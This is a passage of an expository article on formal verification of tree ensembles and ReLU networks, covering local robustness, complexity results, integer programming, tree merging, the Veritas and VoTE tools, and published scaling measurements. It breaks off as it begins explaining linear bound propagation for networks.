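# Benchmarking and scaling of verifiers for tree ensembles and neural networks

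## What a verifier has to decide for trees and for networks

Formal verification determines by exhaustive mathematical reasoning whether a trained machine-learning model has a stated property on every input in some region. A verifier is a program that takes the model and the property and either proves the property or returns a counterexample, an input that breaks it. Ordinary testing can miss such inputs. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) checked models that predict where an earthquake will push the ground sideways against four rules, one of which was that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. An unconstrained model with 82.5% accuracy broke all four.

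Kumar's models were tree ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of many decision trees. Much of the other work on verification concerns neural networks, and researchers often describe trees as easier to verify. For example, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) describes exact verification as generally possible for decision trees, though computationally demanding, and contrasts them with state-of-the-art neural networks. Testing whether trees are easier requires a property that means the same thing for both kinds of model.

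### The models

A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes/no questions until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. In the trees that standard libraries build, each question compares one feature with a threshold. Take two trees with one question each:

- Tree A: if x₁ ≤ 0.3, output −3; otherwise output +1.
- Tree B: if x₂ ≤ 0.4, output −2; otherwise output +2.

A random forest trains its trees independently on resampled data and averages their outputs. Trees A and B output 1 and 2 on the input (0.7, 0.6), so a forest of the two outputs 1.5. Boosted trees are trained one after another, each to correct the sum of the earlier ones. If the first tree predicts 8 for an example whose true value is 10, the next tree is trained to predict the missing 2, and the model outputs the sum. The two kinds of ensemble are nearly the same for a verifier. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) point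 out in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that each is a sum of trees once training ends, except that the forest divides its sum by the number of trees. Boosted trees are usually much shallower, often 2 to 10 levels deep, and a boosted model compensates by using more of them.

A ReLU network passes the input through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, which is the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layer is a plain weighted sum. A network with two features and two hidden neurons could be

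$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The two toy models are this network and an ensemble that sums the outputs of trees A and B. Each predicts "positive" when its output is above zero. On the input (0.7, 0.6), the ensemble outputs 3 and the network outputs 0.5, so both predict "positive".

### Local robustness

The property that most published measurements use is local robustness: no input within a given distance of a given example changes the predicted class. Writing F(x) for the class that the model predicts and ε for the perturbation radius,

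$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

All features may change at once, each by up to ε. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition for networks, and *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses it for trees.

With two classes and a positive score at x, the property says that the lowest score in the allowed region stays above zero. For an ensemble of K trees, where vₖ(x′) is the value of the leaf that x′ reaches in tree k, that means

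$$\min_{x'} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k(x') > 0,$$

and for a network with ℓ layers, weights W and constants b,

$$\min_{x'} \; W_\ell\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cdots \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x' + b_1)\cdots\big) + b_\ell > 0.$$

With more than two classes, the verifier has to show that the predicted class outscores every rival throughout the region.

A closely related task is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the class, instead of fixing ε in advance. Chen and colleagues note that a solver for the fixed-radius question can do this through a binary search over ε. That search takes several runs, and a single check at a fixed radius can be much faster, so run times for the two tasks are not directly comparable.

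### Boxes and polytopes

The two formulas look alike, but the functions inside them have different shapes. A tree's thresholds cut the input space along the axes, so each leaf corresponds to a box. Overlaying the boxes of several trees gives smaller boxes, and the ensemble's output is constant on each. A ReLU network's output is continuous. Fixing which neurons are on and which are off reduces the network to one linear formula, which holds on a polytope, a region with flat faces that can lie at any angle. In the toy network, the boundaries between these regions are the two diagonals of the unit square.

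| Model | Region of the unit square | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A + B | x₁ ≤ 0.3 and x₂ ≤ 0.4 | −5 |
| Ensemble A + B | x₁ ≤ 0.3 and x₂ > 0.4 | −1 |
| Ensemble A + B | x₁ > 0.3 and x₂ ≤ 0.4 | −1 |
| Ensemble A + B | x₁ > 0.3 and x₂ > 0.4 | 3 |
| Network | left triangle (both neurons off) | 0 |
| Network | top triangle (first neuron on) | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 |
| Network | bottom triangle (second neuron on) | x₂ − x₁ |
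| Network | right triangle (both neurons on) | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 |

For ε = 0.1 around (0.7, 0.6), the allowed inputs form a square with x₁ between 0.6 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.7. For the ensemble, this square lies inside a single box where the output is 3, which proves that the ensemble is robust. For the network, a diagonal boundary crosses the square, so two linear formulas apply. The network's lowest output is 0.1, at the corner (0.6, 0.5), so it is robust too. At ε = 0.25, the allowed inputs include (0.7, 0.35), where both predictions flip because the ensemble outputs −1 and the network outputs −0.25.

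A verifier for a tree ensemble has to determine which combinations of leaves, one from each tree, a single allowed input can reach, and whether the leaf values in any such combination add up to a sum with the wrong sign. It never has to account for slopes, because each tree's output is constant within a leaf. A verifier for a network has to determine which on/off patterns can occur and then solve a linear problem within each.

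### Proven, counterexample found, undecided

An instance is one verification problem, consisting of a model, a property and a time limit. In a run on an instance, the verifier proves the property, finds a counterexample, or reaches no decision. Many tools frame the task as a search for a counterexample, so "sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists and "unsat" means that the property holds. People reading a results table for the first time can easily reverse the two meanings.

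A complete verifier settles every instance correctly if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", usually because it computes only bounds on the output. In the toy network at ε = 0.1, the first neuron outputs between 0.1 and 0.5 and the second between 0 and 0.3. A method that bounds each neuron separately gives a lower bound of 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1 on the network's output. Since this is below zero, the method has to return "unknown", although the true minimum is 0.1. The bound is too low because no allowed input makes the first neuron output 0.1 and the second 0.3 at the same time.

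A complete verifier can fix this by splitting on the second neuron, which is unstable, meaning its input can be positive or negative within the region. If the neuron is off, the output is at least 0.2; if it is on, the output is x₁ + 3x₂ − 2, which is at least 0.1. Both cases are safe, so the property is proven. Searching in this way, by splitting a problem into cases and discarding each case whose bound settles it, is called branch and bound.

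A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide every instance only if it has unlimited time. Katz and colleagues tested one on 45 small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It proved one property on 41 of them and ran out of time on the other four. An instance can therefore be "undecided" either because a bound was too loose to settle it or because the search did not finish. Adversarial attacks cannot prove the property in these cases, because they only search for counterexamples. *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) stresses that a failed attack does not imply that no counterexample exists.

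### The worst case

Exact verification is NP-complete for both tree ensembles and ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proved the result for trees by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a tree ensemble. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "p or not q or r". Each clause becomes a small tree with one question per variable. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false, and its leaf holds minus the number of clauses; every other leaf holds +1. With 13 clauses, the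 leaf values add up to 13 if the assignment satisfies them all, and to −1 or lower if any clause is false. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

Katz and colleagues gave a similar construction for networks, for properties that put linear constraints on inputs and outputs. A neuron can represent a clause because 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when at least one of three 0/1 inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof, so the theorem still holds. They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

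Strictly, the NP-complete problem is finding a counterexample. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, so *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) lists network verification as coNP-hard, where coNP is the class of complements of NP problems. In practice, anyone can check a counterexample by running the model once, while a proof that none exists may have to cover a vast number of cases.

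Some tree models are easy to verify. Chen and colleagues showed that a verifier can check a single tree in time proportional to its number of nodes. It computes the distance from the example to the box of each leaf with a different class and takes the smallest. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) gives an exact method for ensembles of depth-one trees like A and B. When each feature may move independently within ±ε, the verifier can minimise each feature's contribution separately and add up the results. According to Wang and colleagues, the problem becomes hard when an ensemble has several trees of depth two or more.

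### Why the shared class does not settle the matter

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so the models that training produces may be easier to verify. Kantchelian and colleagues noted that this might be true of ensembles from common learners, and the same caveat applies to networks. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved under a standard complexity assumption that adding a little random noise to every weight does not make all worst-case networks tractable. Hardness therefore does not depend on finely tuned weights, but the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

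Finer bounds exist for both problems, but they do not predict which model is faster to verify. Chen and colleagues bound the time for K trees with at most n leaves each and d features by the smaller of O(n^K) and O((2Kn)^d). For a network with ℓ layers and at most m neurons in each hidden layer, the number of linear regions grows at most as m^((ℓ−1)d). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that enumerating those regions is essentially the best possible worst-case strategy, given a widely believed conjecture about 3-SAT. Both bounds are polynomial when the number of features (and, for networks, the depth) stays fixed. With four features, and ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 7 × 10¹² for 100 trees of 8 leaves and about 4 × 10¹³ for a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Neither figure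 predicts a running time.

In practice, verifiers skip most of the search space. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLU neurons each, so naive case splitting could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, yet Katz and colleagues proved one property on 42 of these networks with about 52,000 splits in total. Verification time can also vary widely for a single network. In the same experiments, proving robustness for one network and one example took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds at radius 0.1.

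Training can also produce a model outside the hard class. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) require different trees' thresholds on the same feature to be more than 2ε apart. An attacker can then exploit each feature in at most one tree, and exact verification takes polynomial time for the kind of perturbation defined above. Verification time depends so much on the model, the radius and the algorithm that only measurement can show which kind of model is faster to verify.

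### Three questions that get confused

"Trees are faster to verify" can answer any of three questions, and each calls for a different experiment.

1. Which tool is faster on a fixed model?
2. How does one tool's time grow as the model gets larger?
3. Which kind of model is cheaper to verify for a given task?

Comparing tools requires using the same model and property. On a boosted model with 200 trees for recognising handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues report 12.6 seconds per example for their method and around 10 minutes for an earlier one based on integer programming. This result compares algorithms for trees and is not evidence about networks. Even with the same model and property, the faster method computes only a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest harmful perturbation, while the slower one finds its exact value.

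In a growth study, the tool stays fixed while the number of trees, their depth, or the width of a network varies. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found their own tool practical for up to 25 trees and depths of up to 20 on data with few features. They also studied its limits on data with many features. Their growth curve has no direct counterpart for a network, because a number of trees can't be converted into a number of neurons, so comparing 100 trees with 100 neurons isn't useful to a user.

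Someone choosing a classifier for a given dataset wants to know how long a proof takes for a tree ensemble and for a network that do the task equally well, each with a good verifier for its kind of model. The comparison therefore has to include accuracy, time and the share of instances the verifier leaves undecided. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani wrote in 2019 that no established benchmark allowed a direct comparison between kinds of model on both accuracy and formal verification.

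## How tree verifiers work and what slows them

A tree ensemble usually has far too many combinations of leaves to check one by one, so exact verifiers differ mainly in how they rule out large groups of them at once. Three small trees are enough to show how each method works. Trees A and B come from the previous section, and tree C is new:

- Tree A: if x₁ ≤ 0.3, output −3; otherwise output +1.
- Tree B: if x₂ ≤ 0.4, output −2; otherwise output +2.
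- Tree C: if x₂ ≤ 0.5, output +2; otherwise output −2.

On the input (0.7, 0.6), the trees output 1, 2 and −2. The score is 1, so the ensemble predicts "positive". With ε = 0.25, x₁ can range from 0.45 to 0.95, and x₂ from 0.35 to 0.85. The three trees have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 leaf combinations, but x₁ stays above 0.3, so tree A always outputs +1 and four combinations remain.

| Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Sum | Can an input reach it? |
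|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 (x₂ > 0.4) | +2 (x₂ ≤ 0.5) | 5 | yes |
| +1 | +2 (x₂ > 0.4) | −2 (x₂ > 0.5) | 1 | yes |
| +1 | −2 (x₂ ≤ 0.4) | +2 (x₂ ≤ 0.5) | 1 | yes |
| +1 | −2 (x₂ ≤ 0.4) | −2 (x₂ > 0.5) | −3 | no |

The only combination with a negative sum requires x₂ to be both at most 0.4 and above 0.5, which is impossible, so the ensemble is robust. A verifier that treats each tree separately and adds up the lowest reachable leaves gets a lower bound of 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, which is too low to prove robustness.

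### How many combinations there are

A full tree of depth 6 has 64 leaves, so fifty such trees have 64⁵⁰ = 2³⁰⁰ leaf combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If the ε-box (the region of allowed inputs) reaches only two leaves in each tree, at most 2⁵⁰ combinations remain, or about 10¹⁵.

Many of these combinations are contradictory, and how many depends on the features. A tree with two reachable leaves has exactly one open question, meaning one whose answer can change inside the box. If all fifty open questions concern the same feature and have different thresholds, the thresholds cut the feature's range into 51 intervals, so only 51 combinations are possible. With different thresholds, k open questions about one feature have k + 1 possible sets of answers, and the total number of combinations is the product of these counts over all features.

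| Features over which the 50 open questions are spread evenly | Possible combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 5 | 11⁵ = 161,051 |
| 10 | 6¹⁰ ≈ 60 million |
| 50 | 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ |

A larger ε puts more thresholds inside the box, which can make more leaves reachable. If each of 50 trees has four reachable leaves instead of two, the number of leaf combinations rises from 2⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰ before contradictory ones are removed. Deeper trees have a similar effect at a fixed ε because they contain more thresholds, and more of them fall inside the box. The difficulty therefore depends on the number of trees, their depth, the number of features and ε together, so a claim that a tool "handles 100 trees" means little without the depth, number of features and ε.

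Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani saw the effect of the number of features when they counted the regions of constant output in ensembles of depth-10 trees. On a six-feature dataset of simulated vehicle collisions, the count grew exponentially, but each extra tree increased it by a smaller proportion. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels as features, the growth did not slow, and they stopped a run with only five trees after 72 hours. Trees trained on many features rarely test the same one, so few combinations of their paths are contradictory.

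The depth setting can also mislead, because it is only an upper limit. The number of leaves is a better measure of a model's size. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani took 2,520 seconds to verify a forest of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 20 on the collision data, but many of its branches had ended before that depth. When they added noisy copies of the training examples and trained a forest with the same settings, verification took 53,387 seconds, about 21 times as long.

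### The integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues translate the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A general-purpose solver then does the search. The program has two kinds of variables:

- For each distinct question "is xᵢ ≤ t?", a variable p that is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".
- For each leaf j of each tree k, a variable z between 0 and 1 that equals 1 if the input reaches that leaf.

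Four kinds of constraints connect them:

- **Answers about one feature must agree.** If x₂ ≤ 0.4, then x₂ ≤ 0.5 as well, so the variable for 0.4 cannot exceed the variable for 0.5.
- **Each tree uses one leaf.** The leaf variables of a tree add up to 1.
- **Leaves must match the answers.** At each question, the variables of all leaves on the "yes" side add up to at most p, and those on the "no" side to at most 1 − p.
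- **The class must change.** If the original score is positive, the new one must satisfy

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{j} v_{k,j}\, z_{k,j} \le 0,$$

where v is the value of the leaf.

The solver looks for the smallest perturbation that satisfies all of these. If ε is fixed in advance, any solution is enough, and the answer to every question whose threshold lies outside the ε-box is already known.

The program is small. Fifty full trees of depth 6 contain 50 × 63 = 3,150 questions and 3,200 leaves, so the program has at most 3,150 yes/no variables, 3,200 leaf variables and fewer than 9,600 constraints, not counting those that measure the perturbation. Doubling the number of trees doubles these figures, and adding one level of depth roughly doubles them too. The program is hard to solve because 3,150 yes/no variables can in principle take 2³¹⁵⁰ sets of values.

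Solvers cope with this through branch and bound. They get each bound by allowing fractions in place of the yes/no values, which makes the problem easy, and they split by fixing one variable to 0 and then to 1. In the toy example, writing p_B and p_C for the answers in trees B and C, the score is

$$1 + (2 - 4p_B) + (4p_C - 2) = 1 + 4\,(p_C - p_B).$$

Since p_B cannot exceed p_C, the score is at least 1 even with fractions, and the solver needs no split.

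Bounds of this kind are much weaker on real ensembles, where fractions let a tree output a mixture of several leaves. Chen and colleagues tested nine boosted models with standard training and found that, with fractions allowed throughout, the bound on the smallest harmful perturbation was between 12% and 31% of the exact value. Computing the bound was not much faster either. On HIGGS, a physics dataset, it took 50 minutes per example, compared with 68 minutes for the exact answer.

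### Merging trees

Chen and colleagues replaced the general solver with a method that uses the geometry of trees. Each point in their graph is a leaf that the ε-box can reach, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points in which every pair is joined. A clique with one leaf from each tree corresponds exactly to a combination of leaves that some allowed input reaches. In the toy example, no line joins the −2 leaves of trees B and C, so no clique contains both.

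A set of leaves has a region in common if every two of them overlap, because each leaf is a box with sides along the axes. On any one feature, each box covers an interval. If every two intervals overlap, the highest lower end lies below the lowest upper end, so all the intervals share some values. Combining these shared values across features gives a box that lies in every leaf. Checking pairs is not enough for slanted regions, since three narrow strips can cross in pairs without having any point in common. ReLU networks have slanted regions, so their verifiers cannot rely on checking pairs.

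Listing every clique still takes exponential time in a large ensemble, so the practical version lists them only within small groups of trees:

1. Divide the trees into groups of, for example, two.
2. In each group, list all combinations of leaves with overlapping boxes. Treat the group as one merged tree whose leaves are these combinations, each with the shared box and the sum of the values.
3. Add up the lowest value of each merged tree. If the total is above zero, the model is robust.
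4. Otherwise, group the merged trees and repeat.

Merging trees B and C in the toy example gives a tree with leaf values 4, 0 and 0. The lowest of these is 0, and tree A adds 1, so one merge is enough to prove the property.

If the merging continues until one tree is left, the answer is exact. The merged trees grow quickly, however, so a run usually stops earlier with a lower bound. Chen and colleagues used groups of two to four trees. They compared this bound with the exact answer from the integer program, averaging over 500 examples, or over 50 where the exact method was very slow. Four of their boosted models with standard training show the range:

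| Dataset | Features | Trees | Maximum depth | Exact answer, time per example | Merging, time per example | Bound as share of exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 99% |
| Forest cover type | 54 | 80 | 8 | 355 s | 3.39 s | 79% |
| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 8 | 68 min | 1.29 s | 79% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 4 | 23.0 s | 0.585 s | 81% |

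Merging speeds up verification on HIGGS more than 3,000-fold, but the perturbation it certifies is about a fifth smaller than the true limit. The table also shows that the number of trees alone is a poor predictor of solving time. The integer program solved the model with 1,000 shallow trees about 180 times faster than the one with 300 deeper trees, although the 1,000-tree model had far more features.

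### Best-first search in Veritas

Merging trees in pairs takes only about log₂ K steps for K trees, and each step can require far more computation than the last. In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) point out that such runs often stall after a few steps and that much of the merging does not improve the bound. Their tool, Veritas, takes much smaller steps, building combinations one leaf at a time and always extending the one that could lead to the worst output.

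The paper describes the task as finding the highest output. Finding the lowest works in the same way with the signs reversed. For a partial combination s with leaves from the first m trees, Veritas computes

$$b(s) = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{m} v_k}_{\text{leaves chosen}} \;+\; \sum_{k=m+1}^{K} \underbrace{\min\{\text{values of leaves in tree } k \text{ that overlap } s\}}_{\text{best case for an attacker}}.$$

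In the toy example, the search begins with a bound of 1 − 2 − 2 = −3. Choosing tree A's only reachable leaf doesn't change the bound. If the search then adds tree B's −2 leaf, x₂ is at most 0.4, so tree C can only output +2 and the bound rises to 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. If it adds tree B's +2 leaf instead, tree C can still output −2, and the bound is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. Both open cases have a bound of 1, so the search proves the property before choosing a leaf in tree C.

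This is a form of A\*, a standard search algorithm also used for route planning. The bound b(s) is never higher than the score of any complete combination that grows out of s, so the lowest bound among the open cases is always a lower bound on the ensemble's score. To get an upper bound on the minimum score, Veritas gives less weight to the estimated part of b(s), which leads the search to complete combinations sooner. Each complete combination corresponds to real inputs, so its sum is a score the model can produce. Veritas then raises the weight step by step to improve the result.

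Veritas is an "anytime" method because an interrupted run still gives a range that contains the true minimum. A local robustness check can stop as soon as the lower bound rises above zero or the search finds a complete combination with a value below zero. Merging also gives a usable bound when it stops early, but it produces a concrete counterexample only if it runs to the end.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with merging on an MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5, running 1,260 searches for the smallest perturbation that changes a digit into a chosen different digit. Each search computed ten bounds, with a limit of 10 seconds per bound. Veritas reached merging's best bound faster in 98% of the computations, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%. In 99% of the searches, Veritas proved that the perturbation it had found was the smallest possible.

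### Splitting boxes in VoTE

VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), the tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, passes boxes of inputs through the trees one after another. The first tree cuts the ε-box into pieces, one for each leaf that the box reaches. The second tree cuts each piece further, and VoTE drops any empty pieces. After the last tree, the output is constant on each piece, and VoTE checks whether that output is the right class.

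The order in which a verifier explores branches affects how long verification takes. At each question, VoTE continues with the smaller of the two pieces first, because contradictions tend to appear there earlier. This made verification on MNIST about 3 to 12 times faster than always taking the left or the right branch first.

The original version keeps splitting until it has gone through every tree, even if the remaining trees could no longer change the class. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, added a check before each split. It works as follows:

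1. For the current box, add up the lowest values that the remaining trees can output, and then the highest. Together with the leaves already chosen, this gives a range for the output. This rough description is the "abstraction".
2. If every output in the range gives the right class, the box passes. If every output gives a wrong class, the property fails.
3. If the range contains both, split the box with the next tree and repeat for each piece. This is the "refinement".

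In the toy example, VoTE computes an output range of −3 to 5 for the whole ε-box, which is inconclusive. It then splits on tree B, which gives one piece with an output of 1 and another with a range of 1 to 5. Both pieces pass, so VoTE doesn't need to split on tree C.

These are the same two cases as in the Veritas search. However, VoTE takes the trees in a fixed order and needs only a verdict for each box, while Veritas compares all open cases and picks the one with the lowest bound next.

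Checking before each split made verification of random forests much faster. In one test, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani allowed changes only within 5 × 5 windows of pixels. Verifying a forest of 50 trees of depth 5 on the MNIST test set took 21,041 seconds without the check and 91 seconds with it. For boosted trees, the speedup in the same experiments was only 1.4-fold to 4.9-fold.

### What the growth studies measured

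Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos ran the most systematic study of how verification time grows with forest size in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*. They trained random forests with every combination of five maximum depths (3, 4, 5, 7 and 9) and five tree counts (5, 11, 25, 56 and 125), for 25 sizes per dataset. They solved the integer program with SCIP, an open-source solver, on a single processor core with a limit of 12 hours per run.

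Verification time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees cut the time by a factor of ten to more than a thousand. If time grows as a power of the number of trees, a tenfold reduction corresponds to linear growth and a thousandfold reduction to cubic growth. The paper concludes that growth is exponential, but it is hard to distinguish an exponential from a high power with only five values for each setting, and the difference matters a great deal when extrapolating to 500 trees.

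The design also makes the effect of depth hard to isolate, because ε varied between forests. For each forest, Gerlach and colleagues searched for the ε at which an attacker can make about 10% of its correct predictions wrong, and recorded the solver time for the whole search. On the larger or more complex datasets, deeper forests ended up with a smaller ε. A smaller ε allows fewer combinations, so time would probably grow even faster with depth if ε stayed fixed.

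Devos and colleagues dropped the ε-box entirely and stress-tested verifiers on finding the highest output an ensemble can produce on any input. They used boosted models with 50, 100, 200 and 400 trees and several depths on four datasets, with limits of 120 seconds and 4 GB of memory. Veritas gave tighter bounds than merging in every case, and its bounds remained usable for large, deep models. In two cases, though, it found no complete combination within the limits. Veritas could therefore still bound the output with 400 trees, but it did not necessarily find the exact maximum.

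Devos and colleagues also measured how often Veritas finds the exact answer. They generated 2,160 tasks per dataset by putting random limits on the features, so that between 10% and nearly all of the leaves remained reachable. Veritas had 30 seconds for each task. Each percentage below covers 360 tasks. The columns for each number of trees include depths from 3 to 8, and the columns for each depth include ensembles of 25 to 200 trees.

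| Dataset | Features | 25 trees | 200 trees | Depth 3 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 10 | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 90.3% |
| Higgs | 33 | 74.7% | 13.6% | 78.3% | 7.5% |
| Covertype (forest cover) | 54 | 100% | 46.4% | 93.3% | 50.8% |
| Allstate (insurance claims) | 130 | 85.8% | 10.0% | 68.1% | 5.0% |

Adding trees or making them deeper made exact answers rarer on every dataset. The number of features explains only part of the differences between datasets, since Higgs has fewer features than Covertype but was harder. The size of the input region seems to matter more than the size of the ensemble or the number of features. Veritas solved 43.9% of the random Allstate tasks exactly with 50 trees, but it settled 99% of the local searches on MNIST, even though MNIST has six times as many features and Veritas had less time for each bound.

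Calzavara and colleagues show the effect of ε more directly. They ran SILVA, another exact tool that tracks boxes of inputs, on ordinary boosted ensembles with a limit of 10 seconds per instance. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, SILVA left about 2% of instances undecided at ε = 0.005, 24% at 0.01 and 42% at 0.015. The ensemble's accuracy was 0.97 each time.

Some results are surprising even given these factors. In another test by Calzavara and colleagues, SILVA took at most 4 seconds for 500 MNIST instances but between 172 and 3,448 seconds for 500 Fashion-MNIST instances, although the images have the same number of pixels and the ε values for MNIST were twice as large. The ensembles may have differed in size. The researchers had no clear explanation for why MNIST was so easy.

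### The largest ensembles so far

VoTE's published limit on MNIST, with every pixel free to change by one brightness level, is 50 trees of depth 10. Runs with 75 trees of that depth did not finish within the seven-hour cutoff. This limit depends heavily on the time budget, because each run covered the whole test set of about 10,500 images. The boosted model with 50 trees took 23,292 seconds, or about 2.2 seconds per image, so a model that took 9% longer would have missed the cutoff.

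The average also hides large differences between images. In one of the slower runs, a single image accounted for 34% of the total time. A small sample of test images can therefore make a tool look much faster or slower than it is.

Tools tested in 2025 and 2026 have not clearly moved beyond these sizes for exact checks of local robustness. Gerlach and colleagues verified forests with up to 125 trees and a maximum depth of 9. Calzavara and colleagues increased the size of ordinary boosted ensembles up to 125 trees with at most 32 leaves each. They gave SILVA and the integer program 30 seconds per instance, which was not always enough. Their own verifier took less than a second, but it works only on ensembles trained to be easy to verify.

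Verifiers have handled larger ensembles when checking properties other than local robustness. Kumar reports that Varshney and colleagues combined integer programming with a logic solver to analyse how sensitive the output is to its inputs, reaching 800 trees. Kumar's own checks cover the entire range of possible inputs, but his models have only four features. He writes each tree as nested "if–then–else" expressions and passes them to Z3, a general logic solver.

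Ranking these results by number of trees alone would be misleading. Chen and colleagues had already obtained exact answers for 1,000 trees in 2019, at 23 seconds per example, because those trees had a depth of only 4. A useful record would state the number of leaves and features, ε, and the time allowed for each instance.

### Boosted trees against random forests

Boosted trees and random forests present the same kind of problem to a verifier, yet one often takes much longer than the other. Gerlach and colleagues compared eight training methods on six datasets, using the same solver and the same ε for all models on a dataset. Ordinary boosted trees were about ten times faster to verify than ordinary random forests. They were also less accurate on every dataset. The table gives median accuracies, with "Robust Trees" standing for boosted trees trained to withstand perturbations:

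| Dataset | Random forest | Boosted trees | Robust Trees (boosted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Ionosphere | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| German credit | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Adult | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Microsoft malware | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| IEEE-CIS fraud | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Lower accuracy probably does not explain the whole difference in speed. Robust Trees were also among the fastest models to verify, and their accuracy was within 0.03 of the random forest's on all six datasets. Model size is harder to rule out because Gerlach and colleagues tuned each method separately for accuracy and robustness, so the number and depth of trees differed. They suspect that size is only part of the reason and that boosting also produces an easier integer program, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

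Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani compared boosted trees and forests with the same number of trees and the same maximum depth. The boosted models were more accurate and took less time to verify with the original version of VoTE. On the collision data, a boosted model with 25 trees of depth 10 had an accuracy of 95.7% and took 69 seconds to verify, while the corresponding forest had an accuracy of 90.0% and took 286 seconds. The boosted models also had fewer regions of constant output, which could explain the shorter verification times.

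The version of VoTE that checks before each split gave a different picture on MNIST with all pixels free to change:

| Trees and maximum depth | Boosted: accuracy | Boosted: time | Forest: accuracy | Forest: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 trees, depth 5 | 92.5% | 70 s | 84.5% | 7 s |
| 50 trees, depth 5 | 94.2% | 316 s | 86.1% | 851 s |
| 25 trees, depth 10 | 94.7% | 293 s | 94.2% | 12 s |
| 50 trees, depth 10 | 95.7% | 23,292 s | 94.7% | 7,636 s |

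Here the forests were faster at three of the four sizes. Comparing models of equal accuracy does not show which type is faster either, because the two such pairs in the table give opposite results. At 94.2% accuracy, the forest was about 26 times faster (12 seconds against 316), but at 94.7% the boosted model was about 26 times faster (293 seconds against 7,636).

In both pairs, the faster model had 25 trees and the slower one had 50. Increasing the forest from 25 to 50 trees of depth 10 raised its accuracy by half a percentage point and its verification time more than 600-fold. A comparison between kinds of model can therefore favor either kind, depending on the sizes trained, unless it uses the model of each kind that is fastest to verify at the required accuracy.

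## How neural network verifiers work and what slows them

A verifier for a ReLU network has to handle on/off patterns of neurons instead of the combinations of leaves that a tree verifier handles. Most current tools first compute a quick bound on the output and split the problem into subproblems only if that bound is inconclusive. The time for an instance is therefore roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time to bound each one. Some properties of a network mainly affect the number of subproblems, and others mainly affect the time per bound.

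### Bounding the output with straight lines

The toy network from the first section has two features and two hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2), \qquad z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2 .$$

It predicts "positive" when f is above zero. For ε = 0.1 around the example (0.7, 0.6), x₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.7. Linear bound propagation finds a lower bound on f in three steps:

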